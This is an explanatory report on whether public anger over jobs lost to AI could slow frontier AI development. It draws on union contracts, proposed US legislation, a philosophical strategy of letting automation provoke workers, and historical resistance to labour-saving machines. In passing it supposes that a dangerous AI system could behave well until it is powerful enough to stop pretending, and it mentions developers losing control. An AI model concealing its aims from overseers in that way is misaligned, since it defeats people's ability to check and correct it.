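# Could anger over jobs lost to AI slow the development of frontier AI?

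## The question and the steps between a lost job and a slower AI industry

The politics of artificial intelligence (AI) and work is about how workers, voters and governments respond as software takes over tasks that people are paid to do. In the United States in 2026, their responses ranged from a contract for seven booksellers to a bill in Congress that would halt development of the most advanced AI.

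Booksellers at Solid State Books, an independent shop in Washington, D.C., have a union contract that bars the shop from dismissing them, demoting them or cutting their regular hours "as a result of the introduction, implementation, or expansion of any AI Technologies". Their union, the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), published this key clause in *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026). The clause does not restrict what AI companies can build. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, require companies to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a review process in place. Nothing in the summary would stop a bookshop from replacing its staff with AI that is already on sale.

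Some people who want to slow the most advanced AI hope that anger over lost jobs will lead to a measure like the one Sanders and Casar propose. They expect a threat to wages to move far more voters than a warning about catastrophe. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) describes the route they hope for, in which rapid automation puts large numbers of people out of work, labour movements around the world turn against AI, and governments come under enough pressure to agree on an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. Such anger might instead produce better job security and severance while development carries on as before. The difference between who builds an AI model and who uses it helps explain how that could happen.

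### Training and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and use thousands of specialised chips in data centres to run enormous amounts of text through it. The network predicts what comes next in each stretch of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After weeks or months, the model can write fluently, recall facts and solve many problems. The engineers then train it further on tasks with answers that a program or a person can score, such as repairing code. They also test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause mass harm, such as expert hacking or helping with biological weapons. Frontier training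 consists of these computing runs and the research behind them.

Deployment is the use of the finished model, and it involves many more people than training does. Developers usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model, but some publish the weights, and anyone with the right hardware can then run it. A software firm may build the model into a product for call centres, and a call centre's operator then decides whether to buy the product and how many staff to keep. The manager who decides on the layoffs may be separated by several contracts from the people who trained the model.

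Because of this distance, a rule can bind one group and miss the other. A union bargains with an employer, and their collective agreement binds only the parties to it, so Anthropic has no obligations under the contract at Solid State Books. Even the employer may know little about the AI it uses. Global News reported in *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* that a union for Ontario hospital workers asked for advance notice of AI that the hospitals expected to use. An arbitration board refused, partly because outside suppliers often guard the AI in their equipment as intellectual property. A limit on training, by contrast, binds a few companies with very large computing bills, which a government can find easily enough, but the models those companies have already released keep working.

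Training and deployment overlap in places. Data centres both train models and run them, so a temporary ban on building them limits both. Developers pay for the next training run partly with what customers spend on the last model, and partly with money from investors who hope customers will spend more in future, so strict rules on workplace AI across a whole economy could in time slow training too. AI companies also deploy their own models. Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors, and has announced a limit on this use in order to slow training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the end of November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in this way, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

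### What angry workers can ask for

Job protection means rules or contract terms that restrict how employers use AI on workers or in place of them. A training limit stops, slows or caps the training of frontier AI. Compensation means money or services for people who lose from AI, such as unemployment insurance, retraining, a basic income or a public share in AI companies.

Unions and politicians often ask for more than one of these at once. The writers' union WGA East won advance notice of new generative AI systems for 60 staff at the streaming channel CBS News 24/7, which is job protection. The same contract gives current staff laid off because of AI one and a half times the usual severance, which is compensation (WGA East, 2026). The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-oriented think tank, published a brief on unemployment insurance and then *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect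 workers from AI*. Besides the pause, Sanders has proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026).

Under the Writers Guild of America's 2026 agreement, companies must notify the guild in writing when they license scripts to others for training a publicly available AI system, according to Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. Although this term concerns training, it doesn't limit how large a model anyone may train, or when.

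### The six steps

For anger over jobs to slow frontier AI in the way its advocates hope, six things have to happen.

1. AI removes jobs, or hiring that would otherwise have happened (displacement). This fails if AI mostly changes tasks within jobs, or if new work appears as fast as the old work goes.
2. People blame AI for the loss (attribution). This fails if they blame trade, immigration, their employer or themselves.
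3. They organise or vote on it. This fails if those who lose out are scattered, or are young applicants with no workplace to organise in, or if other issues decide their votes.
4. They demand restriction rather than compensation. This fails if severance, retraining or a yearly payment satisfies them.
5. The restriction covers frontier training. This fails if the rules stop at the workplace door, as the booksellers' clause does.
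6. The restriction arrives before dangerous capabilities do, and it holds across borders. This fails if a company trains such a model before the law takes effect, or if developers in another country carry on.

All six requirements must be met for this route to work. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all six would be about 12 per cent (0.7 to the sixth power). At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent. Nobody has measured the real chances, and these numbers only illustrate how quickly the overall chance falls when each step is likely but not certain.

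Anger over jobs may also slow AI without every step on the list happening. People can organise over jobs that they only expect to lose, so the anger may come before the job losses. A politician can use voters' anger about layoffs to push for a training limit that few of those voters had asked for. A law might also succeed only partly, delaying the next frontier model by some months without stopping it, and people who want a slowdown disagree about whether that would be worth much.

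### Why some people want a slowdown, and why others do not

The safety case for slowing AI rests on fears that people will misuse very capable AI and that its developers will lose control of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse. He also wants speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. If that went fast enough, people might not have time to check each generation properly before it started building the next. A slower pace would give researchers time to test models and governments time to write rules.

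Some employees of the leading companies go further and support the bill from Sanders and Casar. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the present path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. People who say such things about their own industry have little to gain by it, which is some reason to think they are sincere. A list of signatories doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

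Amodei wants to slow down but considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that it has large benefits for medicine and poor countries, and that careful developers can build it safely. He also runs a company that sells frontier models, so a pause would cost him a great deal. President Donald Trump opposes even slowing down. He describes AI as a winner-takes-all race in which the United States leads China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

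Sanders answers the race argument with the example of nuclear arms control, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while they were enemies. The heads of some AI companies have said they would join a slowdown if others did. According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. These promises require little of the companies unless others slow down too. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether rival governments could reach such an agreement and check that each side was keeping it.

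People who accept the danger disagree about how much slowing would be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver ought to stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait is like braking from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's models would pass before AI reached the level that worries him. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add a total of twelve weeks.

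### What different kinds of evidence can show

To measure displacement, economists can compare employment in occupations whose work AI can largely do with employment in those where it cannot, and look at hiring as well as job losses. Layoff announcements are weaker evidence because they record the reason the employer chose to give. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) includes figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that US employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts from January to October 2026, about a fifth of the total. Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labour at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often looks like a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that executives wanted anyway. If she is right, the count overstates displacement, but it may still lead people to attribute job losses to AI, since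 the public hears the stated reason whether or not it is true.

Researchers have used earlier shocks to study whether job losses change how people vote. They compare election results in places where factories installed many robots, or where imports closed plants, with results in places where neither happened. These studies have a great advantage over surveys because they record how people voted. But the workers in them lost jobs to older technology or foreign competition, and a swing towards one party does not show whether its new voters wanted fewer robots, higher tariffs or something else.

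Polls can ask about AI directly, including whether people prefer restriction or compensation. But respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. A person who agrees that AI should slow down may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Polls also usually can't show what changes people's views, which experiments can test. If researchers randomly assign people to read about job losses, about catastrophe or about neither, any difference in their later answers comes from the text, so the effects of the two arguments can be compared directly. However, these experiments measure the effect of reading about a layoff, which is very different from being laid off.

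The record of unions, politicians and legislatures bears most directly on whether people demand restrictions and whether those restrictions reach frontier training. Union demands show what organised workers want, while signed contracts and laws show what they were strong enough to get. It also matters whom each clause binds and what it covers. Motive is harder to establish. In November 2026 voters sided against development in nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres, Cameron reports, but electricity and water were among their main worries. Sanders gives both job losses and the risk of catastrophe as reasons for his bill, so even if Congress passed it, the vote alone would not show which reason had persuaded members.

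Judging whether a restriction would come in time requires measuring both job losses and what the newest models can do, because a law passed two years after mass unemployment may come after the capabilities it was meant to prevent. There is little direct evidence on whether AI restrictions hold across borders, so the answer has to rely partly on the history of earlier machines. Those cases can be followed from the first lost jobs to the eventual outcome, so they can show whether resistance slowed the invention of machines or only their use, and whether production moved to places without the restrictions. They are an imperfect guide because most of those machines threatened one trade at a time, while companies sell the same frontier model to law firms, call centres and film studios.

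## The strategic argument for using job-loss anger, and the objections to it

The plan to turn job losses into a ban on frontier research grew out of an earlier proposal about accidents. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) asks how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One possibility is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable, but the paper argues that this faces large obstacles. Governments do not agree that AI threatens human survival. Governments and AI companies also want the benefits of better systems, and none of them can end the race by stopping alone.

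An accident could help remove these obstacles. It might convince governments of the danger and give them an obvious thing to ban together, such as the capability that caused the harm. This would work only if the accident were serious, AI were clearly the cause, and engineers could not promise an easy fix. Cappelen and colleagues point to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But they also note that cars kill more than a million people a year and keep getting bigger.

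Their argument implies that safety technology can backfire by preventing an accident that might have led to a ban. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and research continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets round the same technology and destroys humanity. The philosophers do not conclude that people should stop preventing accidents, since preventing any one of them would spare its victims and may barely change the chance of a ban. They propose "accident leveraging", in which safety advocates prepare to use an accident or a near miss to win a ban.

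Sterri and Skjelbred want the same ban but doubt that accidents will lead to it. Companies can describe a malfunction that kills a few people as a glitch and fix it, while an accident that nearly destroys civilisation may come too late for anyone to regain control. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. They also doubt that it is right to make deadly accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come.

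### The argument from unemployment

Sterri and Skjelbred replace the accident with a wave of job losses. Their argument has five parts.

1. Preventing human extinction, or something close to it, may require a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research. Only strong and lasting political pressure can bring one about.
2. If AI replaces workers quickly, unemployment will jump even if new jobs appear later, because people need time to search and retrain. Some will not bother to retrain if they expect AI to take the next job as well.
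3. These people will be angry, and labour movements can turn their anger into demands on governments in many countries at once. Employers' organisations and small firms may join in if AI threatens their businesses too.
4. Gradual job losses would not have this effect.
5. Safety advocates should therefore allow rapid automation, or even speed it up, and then direct the anger at frontier research.

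According to the argument, sudden job losses cause more anger than gradual ones because people explain them differently. When jobs disappear slowly, many workers find places in other sectors, and politicians can calm the rest with small concessions. Those still out of work may blame themselves for not learning new skills. When jobs disappear suddenly, everyone affected has the same outside cause to blame.

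Some people in the industry expect such a shock. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) cites Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, and argues that the real political backlash has not yet begun. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* (2026), the policy analyst Anton Leicht discusses how even a small rise in unemployment from AI might overturn national politics, especially if AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) take the junior office jobs in which people start their careers. If he is right, anger could arrive well before mass unemployment. But an enforceable worldwide ban would require much more than an upheaval in one country's politics.

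The international part of the argument is weaker. In a published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that discontented workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese AI policy. If unrest in Europe led to a European ban, American and Chinese companies could keep developing AI. Countries that continued could expect faster growth, which would tempt others to leave any agreement. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unemployment to rise in many countries at once, and expect workers in countries that lag behind to see it coming. That answers part of the objection, since unrest would not have to spread from one country to another. But the argument still depends on each government giving way to its own workers, and a government that faces no independent unions or competitive elections has less reason to do so.

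Cappelen and colleagues also know of no good example where fear of labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automating a whole field. However, such fears did inspire a New Jersey law that still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from anger about jobs to a ban on research. Sterri and Skjelbred expect broad support for freezing AI at a level where it can threaten no more jobs, which would protect humanity from more powerful systems as a side effect. However, a freeze would not give a translator back the work she has already lost to an existing model. It would help people who still have jobs and expect a later model to take them, but a rule against replacing staff with AI would protect them about as well and would cover today's models too. Sterri and Skjelbred prefer a research ban for safety reasons, because companies could go on building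 dangerous systems while a ban on deployment was in force. Safety advocates would therefore still need to persuade workers about the risk of catastrophe.

A labour-led ban might also stop research that safety advocates want. Unions could see work on alignment, which aims to give AI systems goals compatible with human ones, as a step towards machines that take jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that labour movements would distinguish alignment work from research that threatens jobs and allow alignment work to continue during the ban, but they offer no evidence either way.

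The economy may also come to depend on AI before the public backlash arrives. AI gets harder to remove as firms build it into their work, and rapid automation speeds this up. Cappelen and colleagues say they are unsure how to weigh this against the extra support for a ban that job losses would bring. The problem is smaller for a freeze that leaves existing models in use. Still, a company that has replaced half its staff with AI will probably want the next version and will have money to lobby for it.

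### Should advocates let the job losses happen?

The most contested part of the argument is that, if only a rapid shock will mobilise workers, anything that slows or softens the shock hinders mobilisation. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They suggest that in the short run this might mean opposing labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and even a universal basic income, since these could reduce the anger.

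Cappelen and colleagues do not go this far. They say their proposal does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense, which means knowingly failing to prevent a harm when others would ordinarily expect help. Campaigning against unemployment support to keep people angry is hard to reconcile with those limits.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious. They argue in its defence that people generally consider it permissible to harm workers through automation, partly because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run. In their view, a firm may replace staff with machines if it gives due notice and follows fair procedures, whereas provoking deadly accidents is closer to terrorism.

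The comparison with accidents is fair, since losing a job is usually much less bad than being killed, but the rest of the defence is weaker. The usual rule covers a firm that wants to cut its costs and would be happy if its former staff found better work, but it does not obviously extend to an outside group that needs them to suffer so that they will revolt. The appeal to long-run benefits also fits badly with a plan to stop AI before most of those benefits arrive. Sterri and Skjelbred could answer that human survival is a far greater benefit. But that answer would justify definite harm now by an uncertain good later, which is what they found troubling about leveraging accidents.

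They also worry that mass unemployment could make catastrophe more likely. Skilled people who are out of work might be more willing to use AI to commit atrocities. Economic collapse could bring authoritarian governments to power, and those governments might be less willing to cooperate on a ban. Rising tension between states could increase the danger of nuclear war or engineered pandemics.

They reply that advocates must permit enough automation to alarm workers but not so much that society falls into chaos. They think this balance may not be hard to find now, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI. Speeding up automation, in their view, could be the right policy for a long time. They also warn that if a government banned deployment and later gave in, companies would release much stronger models all at once, with less real-world testing and a larger jump in unemployment.

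So a sudden jump in unemployment is dangerous if it follows the end of a ban but useful if it starts a movement. Both could be true if some middle speed of job loss would unite workers without breaking the political system. Sterri and Skjelbred do not say what that speed is or how anyone would hold automation to it. Thousands of employers decide separately when to replace staff, and safety advocates do not control them. Slow adoption in the past is also a poor guide to how fast firms would move once competitors had shown real savings.

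Sterri and Skjelbred do least to answer the worry about credibility, which is that workers will not trust organisers who did nothing to prevent the job losses, let alone organisers who welcomed them. They suggest that one part of the safety community speed up automation while another builds a coalition with labour. They concede that the plan might defeat itself if it became known, and leave open whether anyone could carry it out in secret.

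Keeping the plan secret would be very difficult. The plan is published in a philosophy journal, where any union official can read it. According to Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety groups got their money and how it shaped their lobbying. The argument also treats safety advocates almost as a single person who follows the plan perfectly, but one disgruntled employee could expose it. If the secret did hold, the coalition builders would be deceiving the people they claimed to represent.

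The rest of the strategy does not depend on this step. Safety advocates could support unemployment insurance and job protection, and still argue for a limit on training when AI takes jobs. They might have less anger to draw on, but they would not have to hide anything. The practical debate among safety advocates is mostly about whether such an open alliance would help.

### Three options for safety advocates

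In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025), Leicht describes the choice advocates face once AI starts to affect jobs. They can ally with the workers and firms that stand to lose, ally with the AI industry and its political supporters, or stay out of the fight. He does not recommend any of them in that essay.

An alliance with workers whose jobs are threatened by AI suits advocates who want a slowdown. Advocates in California have already sought one, asking the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The drawback is that safety becomes part of one side's platform, which would make it harder for advocates to present their proposals as good for technology when they talk to officials who favour the industry.

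Safety advocates have some reasons to ally with industry. Many believe that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, and they disagree with its builders mainly about how easily things could go wrong. The industry's friends also held power in Washington when Leicht was writing. But if voters turned against AI, a new government might throw out the safety agenda along with everything else associated with the companies. More immediately, Leicht reports that much of the pro-AI faction regards slowing down as unconscionable, so advocates of a training limit would probably have to give up their main demand to join.

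Groups that stay out can offer technical proposals to both parties and avoid either backlash. This can win support, at least where politicians risk little by giving it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Leicht doubts that quiet persuasion could deliver anything as demanding as a development slowdown, because politicians would gain little by fighting for it. Neutrality is also fragile, because if a few organisations take sides for short-term gain, opponents can cite them as evidence that the whole movement is partisan.

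Leicht is more sceptical in the later essay *AI & Jobs* (2025), calling it a mistake to count on job losses to produce political support for strong AI regulation. Politicians can respond to the same fears in other ways, such as by promising new jobs building data centres.

### Would jobs carry safety along or crowd it out?

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) sets out the case for starting with everyday concerns. A protest to stop the AI race, held outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, says the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these as symptoms of one problem, that a few billionaires are gathering unchecked power. He argues that Congress will eventually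 pass something on AI, and that the groups that have organised will decide what is in it.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to approach parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about a data centre. The article also cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. On this view, safety campaigners have little to lose by joining a coalition, because their cause already gets so little public attention.

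The opposing fear is that jobs would dominate the debate over AI. Leicht gives several reasons to expect this. Voters notice unemployment and care about it, and politicians have long experience campaigning on it. When executives presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI computing, at the White House in January 2025, they made dramatic predictions about what AI would do for science and productivity, but reporters repeatedly asked about jobs.

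He also lists ready-made policies that a government could turn to. It could negotiate job guarantees, use oversight rules to make AI harder to adopt, or ban AI from certain tasks, and none of these would affect training. But it could also stop helping the industry with permits, energy and investment. Data centres need all three, so this could slow training even if that wasn't the aim.

A broad movement might also be unable to keep pursuing a technical demand. Leicht notes that safety proposals have to change as AI does. Some campaigners once wanted a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and he says that demand would be unworkable now. Members of a large movement tend to see a change of aim as betrayal. They also want visible results, and a fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible. A contract that saves 200 jobs is much easier to celebrate, which gives the leaders of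 a mixed movement a reason to ask for more contracts.

Allies can also damage a cause by what they say. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language. Leicht would prefer separate, narrow groups that each speak honestly for one constituency, such as labour. These groups could work with safety advocates on a particular bill without sharing a name or reputation with them.

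Both sides can learn from climate campaigning. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said that very different climate groups could work together because they all wanted to slow and reverse warming. Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about extinction share no such goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, fears that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem.

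Climate change also became a partisan issue in the United States. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, blames this partly on activists who confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicions by taking up other left-wing causes. The essay says safety advocates should take only the political positions that their main aim requires. It lists housing and immigration among the distractions, though AI's effect on work is clearly closer to the subject than those are. A commenter argued instead that if safety advocates had joined the left earlier, they would have been warier of commercial motives and fewer would have gone to work for AI companies.

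Some experimental evidence suggests that people can worry about both catastrophe and immediate harms from AI. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. But Leicht fears the reverse, that attention to jobs will displace attention to safety, and the experiments did not test that. They also measured private concern, and people can take on another worry more easily than a legislature can find time for another bill.

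A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose a campaign about jobs reaches 60 per cent of voters, and a tenth of the pressure they put on politicians is aimed at frontier training, while the rest is aimed at severance, retraining and workplace rules. Multiplying 60 by 0.1 gives 6 units of pressure on training. Suppose a campaign about catastrophe reaches only 25 per cent of voters, but three-fifths of their pressure is aimed at training, which gives 15 units. The smaller group then puts two and a half times as much pressure on training, which is what safety advocates want to change.

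| Invented example | Voters who care | Share of pressure aimed at training | Pressure on training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Campaign about jobs | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Campaign about catastrophe | 25% | 60% | 15 |

With the same 60 per cent of voters, the jobs campaign would draw level if it aimed a quarter of its pressure at training. McCoy and Sherman are in effect betting that advocates inside a coalition can raise that share, while Leicht expects it to fall as more popular demands take over. The multiplication also leaves out a point in favour of large campaigns, which is that politicians may ignore a cause until enough voters care about it. In that case, the 15 units might achieve nothing.

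PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, tries to keep the share high by setting a condition for joining. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. A call-centre worker who fears for her job can join if she supports a pause, but not if she only wants better severance.

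## What earlier resistance to labour-saving machines achieved

Earlier workers rarely directed their anger about jobs at research, whereas some safety advocates now hope to turn such anger against AI research. English textile workers and farm labourers broke the machines their employers had installed. American campaigners in the 1960s wrote to the president about computers, and dockworkers bargained with the companies that ran their ports.

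| Case | Who was threatened | What they or their allies wanted | What they got | Did the technology slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Skilled textile workers | A say over machines that undercut their trades | Soldiers, and a death penalty for machine-breaking | Not for long |
| Captain Swing, 1830–32 | Farm labourers | Removal of threshing machines | 252 death sentences | Probably, near the riots |
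| Automation debate, 1960s | Factory and office workers | A guaranteed income | A national commission | No |
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Dockworkers | A share of the savings | A $29 million fund and pay guarantees | No, it spread faster |
| East Coast docks, 2025 | Dockworkers | A ban on full and partial automation | A ban on full automation until 2030, staffing rules and a 62 per cent rise | In part |

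### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed two knitting frames in 1779. Many Luddites had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades the law had once protected, and new machines threatened the value of that training. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes a raid near Nottingham in early 1812 in which masked men with pistols and hammers broke five stocking frames in a knitter's house. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence.

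It is less clear what the Luddites would have settled for. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that they objected to a few owners using machines to take wealth and control, not to the machines themselves. If so, they wanted something close to job protection. Active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, in a textile industry that employed up to a million people. Transformer suggests that unskilled workers, who were used to hardship, saw little reason to join them, while everyone who bought cloth gained from lower prices.

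The hardship lasted much longer than the raids. For roughly three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose but wages and living standards did not. Economic historians call this period "Engels' Pause", after Friedrich Engels, who noticed the pattern while living in Manchester. Parliament still did not limit textile machinery, which counts against the idea that enough economic pain will produce a ban. But most of these workers could not vote, so the comparison with a modern democracy is loose.

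The Captain Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Labourers sent farmers threatening letters signed by the mythical Captain Swing and asked them to destroy their threshing machines. When farmers refused, the labourers often destroyed the machines themselves. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone, and more than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties before the army restored order.

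Historians have disagreed about how much threshing machines contributed to the riots, since there had also been a bad harvest, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached the villages. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this with data from 9,674 parishes. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from farming surveys, then compared the results with records of riots. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one.

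That comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or if parishes with machines differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay soil reduced the number of machines for reasons that had little to do with how angry labourers were. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, though they had no less unrest before then. By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.4 more riots over two years, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The average parish had only 0.3 riots, so the larger figure is better evidence that machines caused unrest than it is of the size of their effect.

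The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where labourers had fewer other jobs available. This supports Sterri and Skjelbred's claim that fast job losses cause more anger when people cannot find other work. Caprettini and Voth cite research crediting the riots with helping to bring about political reform, including the 1832 Reform Act, which gave more middle-class men the vote but did not address threshing machines.

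The riots may still have slowed the technology locally. In an earlier policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2018) report that farmers in areas with riots afterwards avoided installing several kinds of new machine. They also report less patenting near the riots than farther away, a pattern they did not find before 1830. A working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, describes in its abstract a slowdown in both adoption and patenting that lasted for decades. The 2020 article omits this finding from its abstract and conclusions, so it deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots.

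### The automation debate of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of American scholars and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that cybernation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Official unemployment was about 5.5 per cent, but the committee estimated that more than eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count. It expected private industry to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.

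The committee was as alarmed about job losses as anyone is about AI today, but it rejected some authorities' suggestion that technological change be slowed. It called instead for "the encouragement and planned expansion of cybernation" and for an adequate income for every family as a matter of right. A Wikipedia summary quoted by mamund (2017) also lists "government restraint on technology deployment" among the committee's proposals. This would have limited how fast employers adopted machines without restricting what engineers could invent.

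Johnson had proposed a national commission on automation thirteen days before the committee wrote to him. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Johnson (1964) said the country should encourage progress while making sure it did not impose "too great a hardship on individual workers". Congress set up the commission later that year. Its 1966 report recommended public jobs and a minimum family income but did not propose slowing technology. By then unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent, and much of the alarm had gone.

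The mass displacement that the committee predicted did not happen, so we cannot tell from the 1960s what voters would have demanded if it had. But the decade does show that people who expect machines to take most jobs may ask for a share of what the machines produce, which gives them a reason to want the machines to keep improving.

### What dockworkers sold and what they refused

Dockworkers had more power than any of these groups, because a strike at a port can stop trade across a whole coast. In the 1950s, cargo still came off ships in slings, and West Coast union rules limited the size of loads and set how many men handled them. The leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) believed they could hold out against machines for only so long, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. They decided to accept the machines in exchange for payment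 while employers still had a reason to pay.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men", provided they kept the work safe and did not speed it up unfairly. In return they paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all.

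The fund guaranteed fully registered dockworkers pay for a set number of hours a week if the new methods reduced their work. It also paid for other benefits, including early pensions. The guarantee had several limits:

- It did not cover work lost because trade had fallen.
- If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.
- If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could cut their contributions by up to $13,650 a day.
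- Partly registered workers, known as "B" men, could not claim the new benefits, according to Wikipedia's *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*.

FoundSF estimates that the industry saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, which would mean the fund cost employers about 15 cents for each dollar they saved. The agreement also opened the way for containers and container cranes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. In 2008 the union agreed to let employers automate whole terminals, again in return for benefits, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. Under the current contract, the union may not interfere with employers' right to use labour-saving devices.

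The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, has refused more automation. Its members struck for three days in October 2024, their first coastwide strike since 1977. The following February they voted by nearly 99 per cent for a new contract, Fortune (2025) reported. Top hourly pay will rise from $39 to $63 over six years. Harold Daggett, the union's president, valued the deal at about $35 billion.

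The limits on automation in USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the union and the employers' alliance, last until 30 September 2030.

- Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. "Fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction".
- They may not use remotely operated cranes to move containers between ship and shore.
- They may not introduce other new technology until the two sides agree on staffing and job protections, or an arbitrator decides for them. Minor changes that cost no jobs or hours can skip this process if both sides agree.
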